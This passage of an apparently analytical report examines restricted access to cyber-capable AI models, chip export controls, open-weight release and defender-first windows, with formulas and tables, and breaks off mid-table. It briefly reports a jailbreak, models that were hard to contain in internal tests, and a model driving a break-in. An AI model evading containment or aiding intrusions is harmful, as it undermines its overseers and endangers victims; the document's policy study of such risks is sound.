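Developers restrict who may use their models and keep some for their own staff. The US government restricts which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and in June 2026 it also used export law against two finished models. Rivals have had time to respond to most of these measures, so we can compare the date of each measure with the date of their response.

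### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and that similar models would soon reach developers who might be less careful. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the flaws before then. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, though it hoped to sell models of that class once it had filters that could block their most dangerous output. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) explained that Anthropic was most worried about the model's skill at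 turning flaws into complete attacks.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose them for their reach, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital is unlikely to be chosen on that basis. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like these. Even if the number is only 100,000, the 200 or so partners were one in 500 of those in need.

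In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it expected many other AI companies to have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. It added that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it put Fable 5 on general sale with filters and gave approved users Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

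Anthropic withdrew both models within days. On 12 June the government sent it an export-control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the two models off for every customer. It left its other models running, so partners presumably still had access to Mythos Preview. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

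In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It objected that the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, known flaws, which GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. If so, the directive withheld a capability that anyone could get from OpenAI. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

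SC Media reported that the government lifted the directive after Anthropic added safeguards. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so the suspension lasted 19 days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on the fourth day of the suspension, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese developers. Even a short suspension gives customers a reason to arrange a substitute in advance, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a system that spreads work over several models and switches to others if a restriction makes one unavailable.

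Selective access has since become an ongoing practice. In October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which give qualifying security professionals looser filters, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI limits its strongest security functions to members of a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

### How soon rivals matched it

Other developers matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits within three to five months.

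| Model | Available in 2026 | To whom | Exploit writing compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | Anyone with an account | Well behind |
| GPT-5.6 | By July | Account holders, with the strongest security functions for vetted users | Ahead on ExploitBench |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone with the hardware | 50 successes against 56, each in 410 attempts |

GPT-5.5 was a partial substitute for Mythos Preview almost from the start. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview was far better on ExploitBench but very expensive to run. The security firm XBOW compared the two models on its own tests of finding flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that giving an agent built on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results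 for less money. An actor with money but no access to Mythos Preview could therefore make up some of the difference.

OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which by late June beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That ended Anthropic's lead over its main competitor on those tests, eleven weeks after Mythos Preview's launch. An excluded hospital benefited much less, because both companies restricted who could use their models.

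The open release mattered more to outsiders. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, after its trial with security partners. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. The delay was temporary, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the American companies' registration schemes as permanent.

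The exploit counts in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, so in August one company had achieved this but open models in general had not.

Z.ai's announcement came only ten weeks after Anthropic forecast that comparable models would arrive in 6 to 12 months. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived" and described the restricted release as a head start for defenders. Anthropic's forecast may still prove roughly right, because it was about many companies and its window runs from December 2026 to June 2027.

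The best models had also improved by then. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The scenarios differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a difference that large is probably real. Outsiders had caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April but were still well behind the best model of the autumn.

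### What only partners had in November

Restricting Mythos Preview could not keep all of its capabilities out of reach, because other systems already had some of them. Lbath and colleagues date the first expert-level discovery of flaws without human help to August 2025, when an AI system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the new flaws it had reported. By May 2026 anyone could sign up for a commercial agent that did about as well. In October an open-weight model in a published harness reached 94.5% on a working codebase.

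Mythos Preview first showed in May that it could find flaws at an expert level, and confirm them, in code that specialists had already examined for years. In November, both abilities were still documented only at partner level.

Part of this gap may reflect a difference in evidence rather than capability. Lbath and colleagues give their top rating only if the results are checkable or independently confirmed. Anthropic subsidised a very large search, and outside firms checked many of the findings. A public system might be just as good but have nobody to pay for a similar search and checks.

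Expert-level patching was also limited to partners, even though it is mainly a defensive skill. OpenAI's Defense Factory, an automated system that writes and checks fixes for selected organisations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. For publicly available systems, the evidence showed only that most patches were correct. A hospital's software supplier would want Defense Factory at least as much as an attacker would want Mythos.

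### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, and it has revised the limits several times. A developer needs chips twice, to train a model and then to run it for users. The time that training takes depends on how many calculations the model requires:

training time = calculations needed / (number of chips × useful speed of each)

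A company with a tenth of its rival's chips can train for ten times as long, train a smaller model, or find a method that needs fewer calculations. A trained model needs very little computing to produce one answer, but a million times as much to answer a million users, so chips limit how many people a company can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once. Research experiments need the same chips, which leaves fewer for users and agents.

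Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from an American developer. In a comparison that runs to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This gap between countries is different from the lag between open and closed models, although most leading Chinese models are open.

The gap in physical capacity is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia. Huawei's best chips also use more energy for the same work. A training run that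 took three months at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger, if both sites used their chips equally well.

China is only seven months behind despite having much less capacity, partly because its developers need far less computing per model. According to Epoch AI's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and the model scored 19 points higher. xAI used perhaps 120 times as much computing as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which came out four months earlier and scored only two points more, a difference within the margin of error. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and all of these figures leave out experiments before the final training run. Followers also save work by adopting methods that others have published, and possibly by training on the answers of rivals' models.

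Huawei's chips are also becoming a usable substitute. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving users is easier to move to Huawei's chips than training, because a small group of chips can answer a request on its own, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's announcement doesn't show whether Huawei's chips could train a frontier model, or whether Huawei can make enough of them.

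Nobody knows what the lag would have been without controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls did, so it doesn't show what the lag was before them. American companies might have stayed ahead anyway because they had more money, more data or better researchers. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked both the best chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. These controls restrict only the chips.

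The share of the seven-month lag that the controls caused depends on how much they reduced Chinese developers' computing, which is unknown. A rough calculation assumes that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply the frontier's effective computing by ten each year. A follower with equally good methods but half the computing then reaches each level 3.6 months late, and one with a quarter of the computing is 7.2 months late. The controls could therefore account for the whole lag if they cut Chinese developers' computing to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, about half the lag if they halved it, and none if Chinese companies could not have afforded more chips anyway. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and if the frontier advanced more slowly, the same loss of chips would cause a longer delay.

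The controls could also have effects that take years to appear. Data centres built before a rule keep running after it takes effect, so the full chip shortage comes later. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first of a new crop of models trained on next-generation chips, and each new generation of chips leaves buyers of older ones further behind. But a company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to make its software work on Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei more customers and more money to improve them.

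The lag in months also misses part of what the controls may preserve, because it compares one copy of each model. A country with fourteen times the computing power can run fourteen times as many copies, or give each one far more attempts at a problem. In software security, where repeated attempts make up for much of a model's weakness, that could matter more than being a few months ahead. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model but not the computing power to use it on a national scale.

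### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The strictest restriction is to give nobody outside the company access. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than any they sold. According to the article, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest ones safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

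Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

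These measures affect different gaps. Stopping releases widens the gap between Anthropic's staff and everyone else for as long as Anthropic keeps improving its internal models. Delaying the next model gives OpenAI and Z.ai six weeks to catch up, unless they pause too. The two-week wait delays Anthropic's own use of a new model, which might slightly delay the model after that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which may be one reason the estimate is so low.

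We know least about this gap, because an internal model has no release date, price list or public test score. What outsiders learn usually comes from the developer, an employee or an accident. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Mythos became known before its launch partly because Anthropic had misconfigured a publishing system and exposed a draft announcement. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2* recounts that an outside observer had also worked out by 2 April that Anthropic was using an unannounced system to search open-source code for flaws. The public learned of OpenAI's IM1 because it was the main driver of the break-in at Hugging Face. The known cases are a poor sample because they leave out models that stay in use without attracting notice.

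Even an outside test may measure a different version of a model from the one in use. An early internal version of Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate attack in three of ten attempts, and the version that partners received completed it in six. A developer may have several versions at once, improve them weekly and publish results for only one.

The time a developer uses a model privately before announcing it can be a large part of its total lead. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and Anthropic's own staff must have had it for longer. If staff had it for two months before the launch, a competitor that matched it four months after the launch would be six months behind Anthropic. Outsiders also cannot tell whether two laboratories have similar unreleased models. Each laboratory might believe it is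 ahead, and an estimate based on public releases would not show whether either is.

### Delay and prevention

The Mythos restriction delayed access to exploit-writing skill by at most about 20 weeks for someone with no other route, from 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That figure assumes Anthropic would otherwise have sold an unfiltered model to everyone in April. It would more plausibly have sold a filtered one, as it did with Fable 5, so limiting access to selected partners probably added less than 20 weeks.

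Restricting access to Mythos did not visibly slow Anthropic's rivals. In AISI's tests, open models took four to seven months to match closed models that were on general sale. GLM-5.3 took four to five months to match Mythos, at least on browser exploits, even though few people could use Mythos. Z.ai did this by training GLM-5.3 directly on cyber tasks. One case can't rule out that Z.ai might have done it sooner if it had been able to train on Mythos's answers.

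Restrictions on chips may have kept China behind in AI, but they have not stopped it from acquiring the same capabilities later. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index in the three years to the end of 2025, yet Chinese developers took at most 14 months to match each level that American models reached.

The best candidate for a capability that restriction has kept from spreading is expert-level discovery of vulnerabilities in long-examined code. Six months after Mythos Preview demonstrated it, only partners had it. It is too soon to tell whether restriction has prevented the spread or only delayed it, because open-weight systems took almost 14 months to reach expert level on ordinary code.

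Whether restriction has prevented attacks is a separate question from whether it has kept capabilities scarce. Lbath and colleagues found that companies now check the identity of people who apply for restricted models, but found no measurement of how this affects misuse. Attackers have used AI agents in confirmed incidents, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. The time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack had not shortened, but the figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights six weeks later, so the figures can't be used to determine whether attackers had been waiting for a model like it.

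## What open release does to the gap

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to wait for a substitute. In the simplest version of Commey's model, every actor can use the released weights immediately, so each actor's chance of having the capability rises to 1. An actor gains less if it was likely to have a substitute anyway.

Under restriction, that chance is 1 − exp(−λt) after t years. Release adds the rest, exp(−λt), which is the chance that the actor would still have had nothing. Multiplying this by the model's usefulness gives Commey's Proposition 2:

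gain from release = q × exp(−λt)

The formula compares a release on the first day with a restriction still in force at time t. It also gives the expected gain on the day of release if the developer restricts the model for t years before publishing it.

| Actor | Substitution rate | Gain after one year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.387q | 0.058q |
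| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 0.497q | 0.122q |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0.05 | 0.951q | 0.861q |

Release after one year adds 0.110q more to defenders than to adversaries. This equals the entire moat between them on that date, and release removes it by bringing both groups to q. The developer gains nothing from publishing a model it already has, so its lead over each group disappears too.

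Opportunistic attackers gain the most. The 0.05 in the table is illustrative, but they gain nearly the full q at any rate close to zero. Delaying release does little to change this. After three years of restriction, most adversaries and defenders have found substitutes and gain little from release, while an opportunistic attacker gains seven times as much as a defender.

If defenders are the faster group, release eliminates their lead. In the test case where their rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2, release after one year adds 0.819q to adversaries and 0.223q to defenders, which reduces the defenders' lead from 0.60q to zero.

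### When release widens the gap

When the model is more useful to one group than to the other, release can widen the gap instead of closing it. The general rule takes one line of algebra beyond Commey's proposition. With 1 for the fast group and 2 for the slow one, the gap under restriction is q1 × [1 − exp(−λ1·t)] − q2 × [1 − exp(−λ2·t)], as before. Release changes it to q1 − q2. Subtracting the new gap from the old one leaves

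narrowing = q2 × exp(−λ2·t) − q1 × exp(−λ1·t)

or the slow group's gain minus the fast group's. If the fast group gains more, the result is negative and the gap widens.

Release slightly widens the gap in Commey's test case where the model is worth 5 to the adversary and 1 to the defender. The adversary obtains substitutes at a rate of 2 per year and the defender at 0.5. After a year of restriction, their expected capabilities are 4.32 and 0.39, a gap of 3.93. Release raises them to 5 and 1, a gap of 4.00. Although the adversary already had an 86% chance of a substitute, release adds 0.68 to its expected capability (14% of 5) and 0.61 to the defender's (61% of 1).

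The date matters as well. The two gains are equal when

t = ln(q1/q2) / (λ1 − λ2)

which is 1.07 years in this example. Before then release widens the gap, and afterwards it narrows it. By the end of the second year, restriction would have let the gap grow to 4.28, so release would reduce it.

Much smaller differences in usefulness can also temporarily reverse the result. Commey's baseline values are 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, before counting the extra protection from having many defenders at work. With rates of 0.95 and 0.70, release then widens the gap for the first seven months. By the end of the first year, it narrows the gap by 0.05 instead of 0.11.

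### Why having the weights is not enough

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same file, but not the means to use it. Commey accounts for this with a delay between release and effective use, which can differ between actors. An actor gets the capability when it finishes setting up the released model or finds another substitute, whichever comes first.

Suppose again that a security agency needs one month to put a released model to work and a hospital needs fourteen. A year after release, the agency certainly has the capability. The hospital has not yet benefited from the release and still relies on its old routes, which give it a 50% chance of having the capability. The gap between them is therefore 0.50q, compared with 0.11q if the developer had kept the model restricted. The gap closes two months later, when the hospital gets the model running.

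Hardware causes some of these delays, and hardware requirements vary widely between models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models distilled from it, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify R1. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running DeepSeek V3, the model underlying R1, took eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $256,000, not including servers. But one of the distilled models, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), could run on a personal computer.

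Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the small R1 model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found a similar spread among the ten most downloaded open text models, some of which were about 400 times larger than others. K3 divides much of its network into 896 parts called experts and uses 16 of them for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). This saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be ready. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), about 100 times as much as the small R1 model stored at two bytes per parameter.

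Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficiency, but K3 can run on fewer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the project behind a widely used program for running models, describes a set-up with eight Nvidia B300 chips. A second guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, advises using several machines for heavy traffic, which one hospital investigating one incident would not have.

It could rent the chips instead of buying them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on rented hardware for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, at the "spot" rate for spare capacity. Moonshot's hosted service charges $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring the charge for input, renting saves money only for someone who generates more than about 4 million output tokens an hour. A hospital might still pay more to rent so that it can keep patient records or attack evidence away from Moonshot.

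R1's small versions and K3 therefore narrow the gap in different ways. A small model reaches more people but does less for each of them. Suppose that nine in ten organisations can run a small model that does 40% of the job, while one in ten can run a large model that does all of it. The small model raises average capability by 0.36q and the large one by 0.10q, but organisations that rely on the small model remain 0.6q short. Cheap rental raises the large model's figure by letting more organisations run it without owning the hardware.

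Organisations also pay some of the hardware cost only once. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is the same size and runs on a single server with eight B300 chips. An organisation that bought such a server for K3 can therefore run K3.1 Pro without buying another.

The skill to run a model well is harder to rent by the hour. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the software around it fails to pass back all of the model's earlier reasoning, and that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. For the second problem, it advises setting explicit limits. An experienced team will test for such problems and adjust its software, but a hospital's only IT employee may conclude that the model itself is bad.

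Better interfaces reduce the skill that everyone needs. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a well-designed interface lets people without a technical background do technical work, including malicious users who could not otherwise have managed it. A packaged tool built on an open model could shorten the hospital's fourteen months considerably, and it could also save a casual criminal considerable time.

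Using a model well also means fitting it into everyday work. The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from deploying models, adapting them and building them into existing industries. If that is right, two countries with the same weights could still get very different amounts of value from them. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights and the first effective use by each kind of actor. The first three are easy to find. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, while DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it announced the model. Hardly anyone records the date of first effective use, although it determines the gap.

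### More capability in total

When both sides gain capability, their gains partly cancel out in the gap between them but add up in their total capability. With equal usefulness and no delays, one adversary and one defender have an expected total of 1.12q after a year of restriction. Release raises this total to 2q, an increase of 0.88q, which is eight times the 0.11q by which it narrows the gap.

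Numbers matter for the total in a way that they do not for the gap. If release gives the model to a thousand opportunistic attackers, it adds about 950q to the total, while the gap between any one of them and the developer closes by less than q. (Whether the extra capability does net harm depends on what people do with it.)

Commey compares this with the spread of cheap drones in Ukraine. Searle (2025), in *Tactical Reconnaissance Strike in Ukraine*, writes that drones and anti-tank missiles gave the Ukrainians an edge in defending against a much larger and better-equipped Russian force. In the second summer of the war, volunteers and special forces began hitting vehicles with modified racing drones. Accurate strikes no longer required expensive aircraft or missiles, which narrowed the gap between the two armies. By 2024 both sides had greatly increased production of attack drones and could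 make far more precise strikes than before. Russia had the larger industrial base, as well as help from China and Iran.

Cheap attacks also made defence expensive. From late 2022 Russia sent waves of Shahed drones, which cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each, against Ukrainian cities. An interceptor missile could cost about $1.3 million, about 26 times the price of even the most expensive of these drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 Ukraine had brought the cost of defence roughly level with the cost of attack by using acoustic sensors, mobile gun crews and cheap interceptor drones. The technology that had helped the weaker side in 2022 soon helped the stronger side too, and Ukraine took about three years to develop an affordable defence.

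The drone comparison has limits, and Commey uses it only to describe how a capability spreads. Drones need factories, supply lines, trained operators and repairs, and an attack drone can be used only once. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy and can be reused, so a single release can spread much faster than a weapon. Running a model still takes chips and electricity, which makes it more like drone production in that respect.

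### Why developers release models

Publishing weights gives competitors an expensive product for nothing. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why some developers do it anyway. They model AI development as a winner-takes-all race, in which a developer cares only about its distance from its best rival:

lead = own position − best rival's position

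A developer that releases its model openly gains because outsiders fix the model's mistakes and improve it, and because a better reputation helps the developer recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. Open release therefore makes sense only if the developer gains more than its best rival does.

Suppose that three developers stand at 100, 90 and 80, and that each would gain 3 from opening its own model. The third developer's model has little to teach the leader, which would gain 1 from it, while the second would gain 6. If the third developer opens, the positions become 101, 96 and 83. It has cut its distance from the leader from 20 to 18, so opening was worth it, even though the second developer gained twice as much as it did. (The answer would change if the release lifted the second developer past 103.)

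The leader has the opposite incentive. If it opens and the second developer gains 6, they stand at 103 and 96, and the lead shrinks from 10 to 7. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers further behind have more reason to open when everyone else is closed. Total progress would be greatest if all three opened, because opening a model lowers nobody's position. But each developer cares about its lead, and the leader's lead would shrink.

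This fits Moonshot fairly well. When it announced K3, it acknowledged that the model still trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. OpenAI has published gpt-oss while keeping its best models on its own servers, and the race model can also represent this combination. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that if developers can choose any degree of openness, there is always some set of choices that no developer would want to change alone. If each developer must be fully open or fully closed, determining whether any such set includes an open developer is computationally hard in general.

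The race model measures only scientific progress and assumes that developers know how much everyone would gain from each release. It also leaves out customers, although revenue is often a reason to publish. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes open release as a competitive choice that can cut a developer's costs or win price-sensitive markets. Commey adds that open release can draw other companies into building on the model, establish a technical standard or lower the price of a rival's product.

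K3's licence lets Moonshot publish the model's weights and still earn money from them. A company with annual revenue above $20 million must reach an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3 as a cloud service. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this threshold, according to the blog Interconnected. Most lawful users without their own hardware will therefore depend on a company that has made a deal with Moonshot. A criminal group with its own server can ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite allegations that Meta's open models were put to military use in China despite an explicit ban.

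These private incentives make a developer's decision poor evidence of which option is safer. A company that sells hosted access keeps its subscription revenue and usage data whether or not the restriction protects anyone, while one that publishes weights may gain users and influence even if misuse harms other people. Governments add to these incentives, and both the United States and China promote open models. American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

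If only followers publish their models, constrained actors get the followers' capability and remain behind the leader. The race model also implies that this supply is insecure, because a follower that takes the lead has more to lose by releasing its next model and may stop publishing.

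## Giving defenders a temporary lead

A developer can also release a model to selected defenders first and to everybody later. The period in between is a *defender-first window*. It lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have access to it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for Project Glasswing.

### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

Security researchers have long used a similar delay for individual flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits before publishing the details, so that attackers don't learn about it before anyone can fix it. The researcher still publishes eventually because vendors would be in no hurry to fix a flaw that stayed secret, since their customers suffer most of the damage from an attack.

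*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the delay as a game between a planner, who sets the deadline on the public's behalf, and a vendor, who decides when to release a patch. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to finish the patch but still makes it hurry. The industry settled on about 90 days. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if the vendor patches it early, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update.

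*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for such a deadline to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it. Once the patch is out, users must be able to install it before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit.

AI puts all three under pressure. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, someone else would find 1.4% of reported flaws before a 90-day disclosure deadline. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 50%, the share found before the deadline would be 16%. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug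 found with a language model as already public.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) added a hacker who searches for flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can find new flaws easily, because such a hacker will attack whether or not flaws are disclosed. Landolt and colleagues conclude that as AI makes flaws easy to find, controlling information protects defenders less, and they need a lead in capability instead.

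### A race between two pipelines

In Landolt and colleagues' game, a laboratory first announces a window lasting a set number of weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker keeps the previous one until the window closes. The two sides then race over one to three flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action per week.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually over nine weeks, a figure based on the average repair time in the software sector. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it instead of searching for the flaw. Each attack does one unit of damage to the defender, reduced by the share of machines already patched.

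Every step except shipping has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the model in use. A step with chance κ (kappa) takes 1/κ weeks on average, so for a single flaw the average times are

weeks to an exploit = 1/κ(find) + 1/κ(exploit)

weeks to a shipped patch = 1/κ(find) + 1/κ(patch) + 1/κ(test) + 1

For Mythos Preview, the weekly chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. The attacker therefore needs about seven weeks and the defender about ten. The table gives the same calculation for each model in the study, assuming both sides use the same model.

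| Model that both sides use | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Better models speed up both sides, but they help the attacker more. When Landolt and colleagues solved the full game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, in which runners have to keep running to stay in the same place.

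Landolt and colleagues blame the defender's longer pipeline. The table suggests a second cause. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose by a factor of 6.5, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose by factors of only 3 to 3.5. If all the chances had risen by the same factor, the defender would have kept roughly level with the attacker until the patch shipped. The nine weeks of installation would still have delayed the defender, because a better model doesn't shorten them.

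A window improves the defender's position by slowing the attacker down. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender ships a patch after 10.2 weeks on average and the attacker has an exploit after 11.7. The defender then leads by a week and a half on average, instead of trailing by three weeks. In the full game, this gap raises the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowers the attack frequency to 0.26.

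The laboratory loses by waiting, so its payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, with a delay penalty of 1.2. Withholding the model from everyone for all 48 weeks would bring a penalty of 2.4 and give the defender no lead.

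The figure of 24 weeks depends heavily on these choices. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. No public data establish the cost of delay, and Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from the range in which the laboratory faces a real choice. Their conclusion that some window is better than none has stronger support. They redrew the chances at random 150 times for each step from one model to the next, and having a window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

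Even that test relies on language models' estimates. Nobody has measured how often Mythos Preview finds a given flaw in a week. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked them to estimate the weekly chances. The random draws reflect how much the five disagreed, so they don't account for any mistake that all five share.

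The game also makes defence look easier than it is, because the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. Real defenders rarely know that anyone is working on an exploit until someone uses it.

### When attackers don't have to wait

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker stays on the old model until the window closes. Commey instead allows the attacker to obtain a substitute on any day of the window, by any of the routes that excluded actors use.

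For Commey, a window succeeds if defenders finish deploying their protection before the attacker has a substitute and before the public release. Defenders deploy at a rate μ (mu) per year, and the attacker finds substitutes at the rate λ. The chance that defenders finish at around time t is proportional to μ·exp(−μt), and the chance that the attacker still has nothing by then is exp(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over a window of τ (tau) years gives Commey's Proposition 5:

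chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The second is the chance that someone finishes the race before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative deployment rate is 2.5 a year, which means defenders take an average of 146 days to deploy. If sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at the usual rate of 0.95 a year, a 168-day window gives defenders about a 58% chance of deploying before it closes and before the attacker has a substitute. The attacker gets a substitute first in 22% of cases, and the window closes before either side is ready in the other 20%. Lengthening the window can't raise the defenders' chance above about 72%.

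| Attacker's substitution rate | 168-day window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
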